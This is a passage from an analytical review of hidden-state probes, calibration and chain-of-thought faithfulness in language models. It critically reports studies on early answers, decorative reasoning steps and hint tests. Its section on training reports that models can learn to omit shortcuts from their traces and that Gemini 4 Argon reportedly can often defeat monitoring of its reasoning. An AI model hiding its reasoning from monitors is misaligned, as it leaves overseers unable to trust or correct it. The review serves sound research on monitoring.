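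| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Across both models and all four sets, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. The probe also ranked answers better in every case. On EntityQuestions, for example, Qwen's AUROC was 0.913 for the probe and 0.812 for stated confidence.

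The probe used 10,000 labels and stated confidence used none, so Xi and colleagues also rescaled stated confidence with TriviaQA labels. On new TriviaQA questions, this removed the probe's advantage in calibration, with an ECE of 0.013 for the rescaled numbers and 0.015 for the probe. On the other three sets, the rescaled numbers had an average ECE of 0.274, while the probe's figures in the table average 0.056. Rescaling applies a fixed correction, such as changing 0.95 to 0.75, which is wrong on questions where the model is right only a quarter of the time, whereas the probe's scores fell along with the model's accuracy. Rescaling also could not close the gap in AUROC. The labels therefore explain the gap in ECE on familiar questions, but not the rest of the probe's advantage.

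Some of the figures make the probe look better than it is. On SimpleQA, giving every answer a score of zero would produce an ECE of 0.066, slightly better than the probe's 0.075, because the model is almost always wrong. The probe's ECE of 0.014 on EntityQuestions is also partly due to luck. The researchers searched 1,760 combinations of layer, vector type and penalty for Qwen3-14B, using only TriviaQA questions to choose. Among the 40 combinations that did practically as well as the best on those questions, the worst ECE was 0.079 on EntityQuestions and 0.164 on NQ-open. These are still far below the ECEs for stated confidence.

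The comparison also tested only one prompt for eliciting confidence. It told the model to think step by step about its confidence but, unlike Hsiao's grading prompt, did not warn it about overconfidence or have it argue both sides. A better prompt might narrow the gap, but Xi and colleagues expect that wording is not the only cause. They cite Kumaran (2026), who found that a model's stated confidence is a far better predictor of whether it will submit an answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right.

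A probe fitted to trivia also has trouble with math. On MATH-500, where Qwen3-14B was right 94% of the time, the trivia probe ranked answers much better than stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638), but its scores were much less accurate as probabilities (an ECE of 0.398 against 0.045).

### How much is already in the text

Yuan and colleagues fitted a probe directly on mathematics, using labels from only 100 problems. With Qwen2.5-3B, it reached an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 new problems, compared with 0.674 for stated confidence and 0.823 for agreement among five sampled answers. Probes for the other four models with results on new problems scored lower, from 0.724 to 0.852, and the paper doesn't compare them with stated confidence in the same way. Even for Qwen2.5-3B, a separate analysis of 89 traces gives 0.800, so 0.95 is a poor guide to what a new probe will achieve.

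Yuan and colleagues argue that hidden states contain information that the text does not show. They trained one classifier on the words in the first reasoning step and another on the hidden state at the end of that step, to predict whether the trace would end in the right answer. The word classifier had an AUROC of 0.590 and the hidden-state classifier 0.787. But the 95% confidence interval for the hidden-state classifier runs from 0.634 to 0.840, and counting words is a crude way to represent a step's content.

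Hidden states add much less when the text-based predictor they are compared with is stronger. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems, using 144,000 traces from each. A hidden-state probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the position of the answer, the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The difference was reliable, but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum.

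The hidden states added more on trivia than on mathematics. Xi and colleagues tried a classifier that combined trace length, stated confidence, token probability and a count of hesitations, and its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.858, against 0.948 for the probe. One plausible reason for the difference between subjects is that a long mathematical trace shows many signs of difficulty, such as restarts and repeated checks, while the text may show far fewer when a model only partly recalls a fact.

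If a probe predicts reliability better than the confidence a model states when asked, the stated confidence leaves out some information. That information may not be confined to the model's hidden states, so customers of closed models may be able to recover part of it from the reasoning trace, if the provider shows one.

### Ranking questions and ranking answers

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 usually can't pick the right answer out of several attempts at the same question, because AUROC normally pools answers to many different questions.

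Suppose a model answers question A ten times and gets it right nine times, and a probe gives all ten answers a score of 0.9. The model also answers question B ten times and gets it right once, and the probe gives all of those answers 0.1. There are ten right and ten wrong answers in total, and so 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 81 pairs, the right answer comes from A and the wrong one from B, so the right answer has the higher score. In one pair it is the other way round. The remaining 18 pairs are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore

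$$\frac{81 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 18}{100} = 0.90$$

Within each question, however, all the answers have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and choosing the highest-scoring answer would mean choosing at random. The probe is still perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right, as are 10% of those with a score of 0.1.

Real probes do somewhat better than this one. Xi and colleagues computed a probe's AUROC separately for each question that had both right and wrong answers among its ten samples. For Qwen3-14B, this within-question AUROC was 0.743 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.948 when pooled across questions, and 0.561 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.705. Over all four datasets, it was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. The models' stated confidence did worse, at 0.596 and 0.544, but the frequency of an answer among the samples did about as well as the probe, at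 0.637 and 0.669.

The same weakness appears when the probe is used to choose answers. With 32 samples per question on TriviaQA, choosing Qwen's answer with the highest probe score gave 77.8% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer. At least one sample was right for 87.9% of the questions, so both methods missed many available right answers. On NQ-open, the probe reached 45.8% and majority voting 49.2%. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the probe did better in three and majority voting in five, mostly by less than about a point.

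Yuan and colleagues found a larger deficit in mathematics. With twelve traces per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, a random choice 56% and the majority answer 75%. At least one trace was right for 88% of the problems. They also compared right and wrong traces for the same problem on the 18 problems that had both, and the probe's scores differed by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, almost exactly what Xi and colleagues measured on factual questions.

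These probes seem mostly to detect whether the model can answer a question. That makes them more suitable for deciding which questions to pass to a person than which of the model's answers to keep. Xi and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and used their probe to produce confidence scores for further training rather than to select answers.

These signals can miss errors even when they are used only to decide which questions to pass on. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. On questions where the model favoured the same wrong option in all four, only 4% of its answers were right, yet its stated confidence averaged 0.89 and the probe score averaged 0.67. The probe score was closer to the actual accuracy, but a system that passes on only answers scoring below 0.5 would still let many of these errors through. Majority voting can't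 catch them either, because the majority is wrong.

### A hidden-state score without labels

All of these probes need labelled answers, which are hard to get for tasks without a clear right answer. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, propose a score that needs neither labels nor fitting. It measures how far the hidden states move from one token to the next:

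$$A_t = \sum_{l} w_l(t)\,\lVert h_l(t) - h_l(t-1) \rVert, \qquad S = \frac{A_2 + A_3 + \dots + A_T}{T-1}$$

Here h is the hidden state at layer l and token t, A is the weighted movement at one token, and the score S is the average of this movement over the trace. The weights w at each token add up to 1 and are largest for the layers that change the vector most at that token. A high score means that the hidden states move a lot in those layers.

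In the reasoning models that Furuya and Tanimura tested, right answers tended to have higher scores than wrong ones. The difference was largest in mathematics and the scientific subjects of MMLU-Pro. It was much smaller in subjects such as law and history, which depend more on recalling facts, and in models without training for extended reasoning. The trivia probe showed nearly the opposite pattern, since its probabilities were accurate for recalled facts and badly off in mathematics.

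Counting tokens also predicts correctness without labels, because reasoning models tend to write shorter traces for problems they get right. In several comparisons, it worked about as well as the hidden-state score. The hidden-state score captures more than length, since it still separated right from wrong answers among traces of similar length in a check with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. But anyone with access to the output can count tokens, so a hidden-state method has to predict correctness better than token counts do to justify the extra access it needs.

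### Finding the step where a trace fails

A score for the whole trace doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Locating the error would let a system go back to the last sound step and continue from there.

Subhnil and colleagues define the failing step by what the model could still have achieved. They cut a wrong trace off after various steps and let the model continue several times from each cut. Let V_t be the share of continuations from step t that reach the right answer. The best value still reachable, and the failing step, are then

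$$V_t^{*} = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}, \qquad t_{\text{fail}} = \min\{\,t : V_t^{*} \le 0.1\,\}$$

Suppose the researchers run eight continuations after each of steps 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and these succeed 5, 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0 times. No continuation succeeds from step 6, but two do from step 8, so the trace was still recoverable at step 8 and the failing step is 10. By this definition, a step can contain an error without being the failing step if the model can still notice and correct the error.

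More than half of the wrong traces had no such step, because the model almost never solved the problem even when starting afresh. Others remained recoverable to the end. With a cutoff of 0.5, the correctness probe for the 8-billion-parameter model missed 80% of the wrong traces on problems the model almost never solved, 82% of those that became unrecoverable partway through, and 47% of those that stayed recoverable. The high overall miss rate is partly due to the cutoff. Only about 17% of this model's traces were wrong, so a calibrated probe will seldom put the chance of success below 0.5.

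The uneven pattern depends on how the researchers trained the probe. The correctness probe gave a trace with a failing step a higher score than a recoverable one in 76% of pairs. Another probe, which read the same hidden states but learned from the success rates of continuations, did so in only 40%. The probes also differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, a probe's errors don't directly show what the hidden states contain.

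The researchers also trained a probe to locate the failing step, using traces in which they had already found it. They compared it with a rule that uses only the length of the trace and always picks the same relative position. That position is fairly late because the typical failing step came about 70% of the way through the smaller model's traces. On 2,289 new traces from that model, the probe came within two steps of the failing step 46.3% of the time, and the rule did so 46.9% of the time. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points over the rule with one choice of training settings and a smaller, uncertain gain with the other. For the larger model, a different probe scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

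These results don't prove that the hidden states lack the information. Because of an indexing fault, the software read each hidden state somewhat too early in the text, and for about half of the traces the reading for the last step came from an earlier step. The targets are also noisy, since they depend on 4 to 16 continuations at every second step. The small gain from averaging suggests that the probes picked up something beyond length.

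Sampling continuations can locate the failing step without a probe. A simulated search using stored success rates came within two steps of the target 80% of the time after checking about seven points per trace. That figure isn't directly comparable with the probe's, because the same success rates define the target. Sampling also requires knowing the right answer, so it is more useful for building training data than for monitoring a model in use.

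### Predicting an agent's success

An agent is a model that acts over several turns, for example by running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict whether such an agent would complete its task. Three open-weight coding models worked on 200 Linux command-line tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python problems, with at most ten turns for each.

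Their best method averages the final layer's hidden states at the end of each action in an attempt, leaving out the final "submit". It compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic probe to them. The table compares the AUROC of this action probe, on tasks left out of the fitting, with that of a score based on the attempt's token probabilities and that of a classifier that uses how such observable signals change from turn to turn.

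| Model and task | Token probabilities | Changes over turns | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, command line | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, database | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, command line | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, database | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
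| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, command line | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, database | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.784 |

The action probe was the best of the three methods in eight of the nine cases, and its AUROC was on average 0.064 higher than the turn-by-turn classifier's. In the remaining case, a second hidden-state method, which measures how far the hidden states move between the stages of each turn, did best (0.727). That method did worse than the turn-by-turn classifier in four of the other eight cases, so performance depends on how the hidden states are read as well as on having access to them.

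Token probabilities did little better than chance in most cases, even though they often looked well calibrated. For DeepSeek-Coder on the command line, their ECE was 0.006, the lowest for that task, but their AUROC was 0.482. A score that stays close to the agent's overall success rate, here 22.5%, produces this combination of low ECE and near-chance AUROC.

Mammen and colleagues show that hidden states improve on token probabilities for these tasks, but they did not test whether hidden states also improve on asking the agents how confident they were. The probe also averages over all of the agent's actions, so the reading they tested is complete only when the agent is ready to submit. A warning at that point could still prevent a wrong submission, but it would be too late to stop the agent from deleting a file earlier in the task.

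## Detecting whether the written reasoning produced the answer

We can check a model's accuracy with an answer key and its calibration by recording its confidence, but neither check shows whether the written reasoning helped produce the answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1. This is a correct way to add, but the description didn't reveal that Claude had used a different method. Faithfulness is therefore the strongest reason to examine a model's internals, because faithfulness depends on how the model actually computed the answer.

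*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "faithful". A trace can be faithful because it determines the answer or because it reflects the computation behind the answer. Researchers can test the first by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes, but a trace that passes this test can still leave out the real reason for the answer.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

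If a model has already settled on its answer when it starts to reason, the written reasoning may only justify that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for such early answers in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of two-option question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a claim about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers stored the hidden state at the final colon, before the model wrote anything.

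Their probe is simpler than the ones fitted by logistic regression. For each task they used 500 questions, averaged the hidden states that came before a "yes" answer, did the same for "no", and subtracted:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between its hidden state and w. A high score predicts that the model will answer "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. Gemma 2 2B answered 77% of the anachronism questions correctly, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.997, so the probe must have predicted most of the wrong answers too.

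The researchers also altered the reasoning on 50 correctly answered questions per model and task. They either replaced the trace with three dots or had GPT-5 edit it to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed, trace removed | Answers changed, trace falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
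| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The results with falsified traces are mixed, although Cox and colleagues stress how often the answers stayed the same. For Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, the probe's AUROC rounded to 1.000, yet falsified reasoning changed 39 of the 50 answers. The model didn't need its reasoning to reach an answer, but it mostly followed the reasoning when that pointed to the other answer. The probe therefore detects something closer to a leaning than a decision, and later reasoning can still overturn it.

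The researchers think the probe picks up general concepts, such as "impossible" or "unacceptable", rather than a stored answer. One of their questions has a soldier speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. If the hidden state represents something impossible in that scene, the probe can predict the answer, even if the model then works through the dates and relies on what it has written.

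To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every token the model wrote. They report that this changed more than half of the answers. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a model too disrupted to reason would guess, and a guess between two options changes a right answer half of the time. Random directions of the same length pushed the rate of changed answers towards 50%. But w changed more answers than random directions in every combination of model and task, most clearly in the larger models.

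Some of the steered traces invented facts to support the new answer. One model, asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, equated it with whistleblowing and approved. Other traces kept their true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called that statement implausible. Cox and colleagues take the second kind as a sign that the answer bypasses the written reasoning. However, they also steered at the token where the model gives its answer, so the steering could have changed the answer directly, even if the unsteered model relies on its written reasoning. And in a sample of 200 steered traces, 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general damage to the reasoning.

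Early answers are also much harder to detect on tasks where reasoning substantially improves accuracy. Logical deduction, the task on which reasoning helped most, had the lowest AUROCs. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on it from 65% to 90%, for example. In gpt-oss-20b, the one model tested that had been trained to reason at length, the AUROC stayed above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering along w changed hardly any more answers than steering in a random direction. Results from models without such training may therefore generalize poorly to the reasoning models most people now use.

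An early answer can also be found without reading hidden states. Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section and made it answer at once. On 67% of questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in only 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 points. This test requires control over the beginning of the model's output, but no probe or labelled examples. Reasoning may have changed the answer on the other third of the questions, although some of those differences are probably chance, since the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

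### Which steps affect the answer

Only some of the steps in a trace may affect the answer. The necessity measure used in the film-review experiment identifies these steps by deleting each step in turn and counting changed answers. It misses effects too small to change the answer and steps whose content appears elsewhere in the trace. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a score based on token probabilities.

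They alter a step slightly, usually by changing its numbers, then cut the trace off after it and make the model answer. The score compares the probability of the model's original answer y* with the step intact (s) and altered (s′). They do this once with the earlier steps C as written and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well (C′):

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\bigl|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\bigr| + \bigl|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\bigr|\Bigr)$$

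Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21. Deleting the step would have suggested that it hardly mattered, although it can support the answer on its own when the earlier steps are not intact.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics from the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, the best of the eight models. Decorative steps appeared between steps that mattered, and some were steps in which the model checked its own work. In the clearest example, they corrupted the numbers earlier in a trace but left a correct self-check in place, and the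 model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer.

These percentages probably overstate how much of a trace doesn't contribute to the answer. The researchers make the model answer immediately after the step they are testing. In a ten-step problem, the probability of the right answer is near zero after step two, whether or not that step is intact, so step two scores near zero even if all the later steps build on it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average.

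Their pruning test only partly answers this objection. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But a model can read the answer off the remaining steps even if it couldn't have written them without the steps that were removed. A training experiment gives better evidence. After fine-tuning on 300 pruned traces, the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per problem on MATH instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share that remained.) So the model could learn to do without about a third of its text, much less than the number of decorative steps in some models would suggest.

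### Harder questions, more influential reasoning

To avoid the forced-answer problem, Jia and Mu take a trace that led to a right answer, corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and let the model continue from there. If the model still gets the answer right, the corrupted step didn't determine the outcome. The table shows how often the model ended with a wrong answer instead, with its normal accuracy in brackets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a mix of difficult reasoning tasks.

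| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, the corrupted step did more damage on question sets the models found harder. Because the kinds of corruption differed between the sets, Jia and Mu also compared results for the same kind of corruption. Changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on a harder multistep arithmetic task. Within MMLU, where the format and the types of corruption were the same throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the global facts subject.

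The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is too high because the software marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample that two people labelled, the rates were 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K. The benchmarks stay in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

DeepSeek's model, which learned from the traces of a reasoning model, followed corrupted steps much less often. As Cox and colleagues point out, a model that knows the right answer should arguably ignore a mistake planted in its reasoning, although its reasoning is then scored as having no influence in this kind of test. A low rate can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use its trace or that it uses the trace and checks it.

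Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring models by reading their traces. They conclude that on easy tasks the trace carries no signal, and that on hard tasks the model follows a wrong step before anyone can intervene. The claim about hard tasks holds only if nobody reads the trace until the model has acted. If a person or a program can read the trace before anything depends on the answer, reading it is most worthwhile on hard tasks.

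A linear probe on Gemma's hidden states identified cases in which the model ignored the corruption without mentioning it with an AUROC of 0.85, and cases in which it followed the corruption with an AUROC of 0.78. However, another language model produced most of the labels, and steering along the probe's direction mostly failed to change the behaviour.

A related method tracks a single concept through the trace. Researchers collect the hidden states for contrasting examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and take the difference of the averages as a concept direction v. They then project the average hidden state of each reasoning step onto it:

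$$c_i = \frac{\bar{h}_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A run of values such as 0.2, 0.3, 1.4 and 1.5 would suggest that the third step moved the model towards the concept and that the move lasted. If a planted argument raised the value to 1.4 and the next step brought it back to 0.3, the model probably discarded the argument. With a safety direction in Qwen3-4B, altered reasoning again had only a brief effect in easy cases and a sustained one in hard cases. The values are only correlational evidence until someone also checks the answer. Researchers also have to choose the concept in advance, so a direction for safety wouldn't reveal that the model had copied its answer from a hint.

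### Changing the evidence behind a forecast

The methods described so far alter the trace. Sarfati and colleagues instead removed news articles from the prompt and tested whether a probe would register changes that the written reasoning left out. The probe reads hidden states from layer 20 of Eternis-Forecaster 8B and estimates whether the forecast will be right. For each pair of prompts, the researchers compared the shift in the model's stated probability with the shift in the probe's estimate.

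Across 1,792 pairs, the shift in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the shift in the forecast, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The change in the text had a correlation of 0.215 with the forecast shift. In the 107 cases where the forecast clearly moved and the text did not, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector on this basis.

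The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The text figure comes only from the 1,303 pairs with a removed article, while the probe figure also includes 489 pairs in which the researchers inserted a misleading article written by Claude. The researchers also measured change in the text by word and character overlap, which gives a reworded sentence more weight than a single added "not". A language model asked to compare the two traces might have found more.

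The probe has a more basic limitation as a lie detector. Its reading moves when the forecast moves, but anyone can already see that movement by running the model with and without an article. This comparison exposes the hidden influence even in a closed model that returns only text. The probe would add something if it could flag an undisclosed influence from a single run, when nobody has thought to remove the article, but the study did not test that.

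The inserted articles also show that omission depends on the situation. The model adopted the misleading evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.5%. The two experiments count their cases differently, so these results don't establish a tenfold difference. Still, a model may well be more likely to mention a striking new article than to note the absence of one it never saw.

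### Training that changes what a trace discloses

Training can weaken the link between what a model does and what it writes. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Someone monitoring only the text would see the same improvement in both cases. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in thezvi's commentary *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors or using the monitors' output as a training signal. Google says it does this to preserve its ability to monitor the models' reasoning.

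The number of shortcuts a trace mentions can therefore depend on the model's training as well as on what the model did, so a monitor that was reliable before a round of training may not be reliable after it. This is a reason not to rely on text alone. It is a weaker reason to use hidden states, because watching the model's actions can also expose a shortcut that the trace leaves out. It is unclear how much training weakens monitoring in practice. In thezvi's view, approaches like Google's have not meaningfully degraded monitoring so far, although indirect pressure from training may be one reason it is getting harder.

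Models may be less able to hide their reasoning on hard tasks. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that models rely more on their reasoning traces as questions get harder.

### Does leaving out a hint prove unfaithfulness?

Much of the evidence that models leave things out of their written reasoning comes from hint tests. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint towards a different option, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. If the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the researcher counts it as unfaithful. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used hints this way. According to Cox and colleagues, the models revealed that they had used the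 hints in less than 20% of cases.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread over many layers and thousands of numbers, so a few sentences have to leave most of it out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favours an option, a label in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the option. By the standard test, at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful in every setting.

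The traces that had failed then underwent other tests. Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. Another test trains the model to forget one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way had a step that affected the answer. A further analysis found that a trace can pass on part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

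So leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. But these tests show that the trace influenced the answer, not that it disclosed what influenced the trace. Suppose a professor's remark leads a model to argue for option B, and that argument leads it to answer B. The reasoning produced the answer, but a reader can't tell that the remark prompted the reasoning. The hint test is therefore suited to detecting undisclosed influences, even if "unfaithful" is too strong a word to apply to every failure.

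Zaman and Srivastava's other argument rests on repeated sampling. If the model simply had no room for the hint in one trace, they reason, it should appear in others. Take n traces that switched to the hinted answer, of which c mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions it reached almost 0.9 for gemma-3-4b at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. A model can score this high while leaving the hint out of most traces, and most users see only one. If 16 of 128 traces mention the hint, the chance is 0.125 for one trace and 0.90 for sixteen. With the metadata and black-square hints, drawing more traces made little difference, so a user who read thirty would probably still not learn of the hint.

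## Using internal signals to stop, select and train

Most methods that act on an internal signal work in a loop. The model writes part of its trace, software computes a signal from that part, and a decision rule uses the signal to pick an action. The action changes what the model writes next, and therefore the next signal.

### Deciding what the model can still see

Gong and colleagues propose a method called State of Thought in place of formats imposed from outside. It controls which earlier sentences of the trace stay in the model's context and when the reasoning ends, without changing the model's weights.

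After each sentence, software computes four numbers. Let h be the final-layer hidden state at token i of sentence t, which has n tokens, and let u be the average of these hidden states over the sentence. The first three numbers are

$$\delta_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} \lVert h_{t,i} \rVert^2 - \lVert u_t \rVert^2, \qquad v_t = \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad c_t = \cos(u_t - u_{t-1},\; u_{t-1} - u_{t-2})$$

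The dispersion δ measures how widely the hidden states within a sentence scatter around their average. The step length v is the distance between that average and the previous sentence's average, and c compares the direction of this step with that of the step before. H is the entropy of the token probabilities, averaged over the sentence. For example, if each vector had only two entries and the averages for three consecutive sentences were (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the last step would have length 4, and c would be 0 because the path turned a right angle. If the path had continued straight, c would be 1, and if it had turned back, c would be −1.

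A small controller uses only these numbers, not the text itself, to decide which earlier sentences to keep in the context and when to stop. To score an earlier sentence, it takes the four numbers for that sentence, the four for the current one, their differences and their products, 16 in all. A network with 32 hidden units and 577 parameters converts these into a score, and sentences that score high enough stay in the context, up to a length limit. For stopping, four weights and a constant turn the current sentence's numbers into a probability, and the model gives its answer once this exceeds 0.5. The controller has 582 parameters in total.

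Gong and colleagues fitted the controller to traces the model had already written, labeled with which earlier sentences were useful and when the reasoning could have stopped. On new problems, its scores separated useful from useless sentences with an AUROC of 0.779. However, a sentence's usefulness label depended partly on whether its four numbers were compatible with the current ones, so the controller was partly recovering a rule based on its own inputs.

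The researchers compared State of Thought with twelve other methods on sixteen benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Best competitor | State of Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.0 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 81.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 58.2 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 64.8 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 6.2 | 1.7 | 19.8 | 40.5 |
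| FOLIO (logic) | 29.6 | 4.9 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 48.0 | 32.8 | 57.0 | 69.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 59.2 | 37.2 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 55.2 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 46.8 |

State of Thought was the best method on 13 of the 16 benchmarks. The paper reports that it improved accuracy on this model by 89.8% over the mean baseline, but that mean includes methods that hardly worked. On GSM8K, the twelve competitors average 67.1%, partly because one of them, a short prompt made of trained vectors, scored zero. State of Thought beats this average by 22%, but is only one point ahead of the step-by-step prompt and 1.8 points behind a vote among three sampled traces.

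### How much of the gain comes from weak baselines

The step-by-step prompt did worse than no prompt on most of the benchmarks in the table. On FOLIO, where the model has to call a conclusion true, false or uncertain, guessing would get about a third right, but the prompt scored 4.9%, and 0.0% with Qwen2.5-14B. Scores this far below guessing suggest that the scoring software could not use most of the answers, as with Kimi-K2.5's direct answers on the film reviews. A different prompt, which has the model draft, criticise and revise its answer, scored 61.1% on FOLIO with Qwen. State of Thought scored 66.5%, which is 66.5 points above the step-by-step prompt but only 5.4 points above the revision prompt.

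Scoring probably explains the DROP result as well. The benchmark scores an output by how much its words overlap with the reference answer, so a correct one-word answer inside a 100-word output gets about 2%, close to the prompt's 1.7%. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues used three standard methods to judge whether Claude Opus 4.7's answers on DROP were right. These judgments matched the paper's marking on only 1–4% of questions, which would make sense if nearly all of Claude's answers were marked wrong.

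Across the three quantitative benchmarks, State of Thought led the step-by-step prompt by an average of 10.3 points. When each benchmark is weighted by its number of questions, DROP alone accounts for 9.7 of those points.

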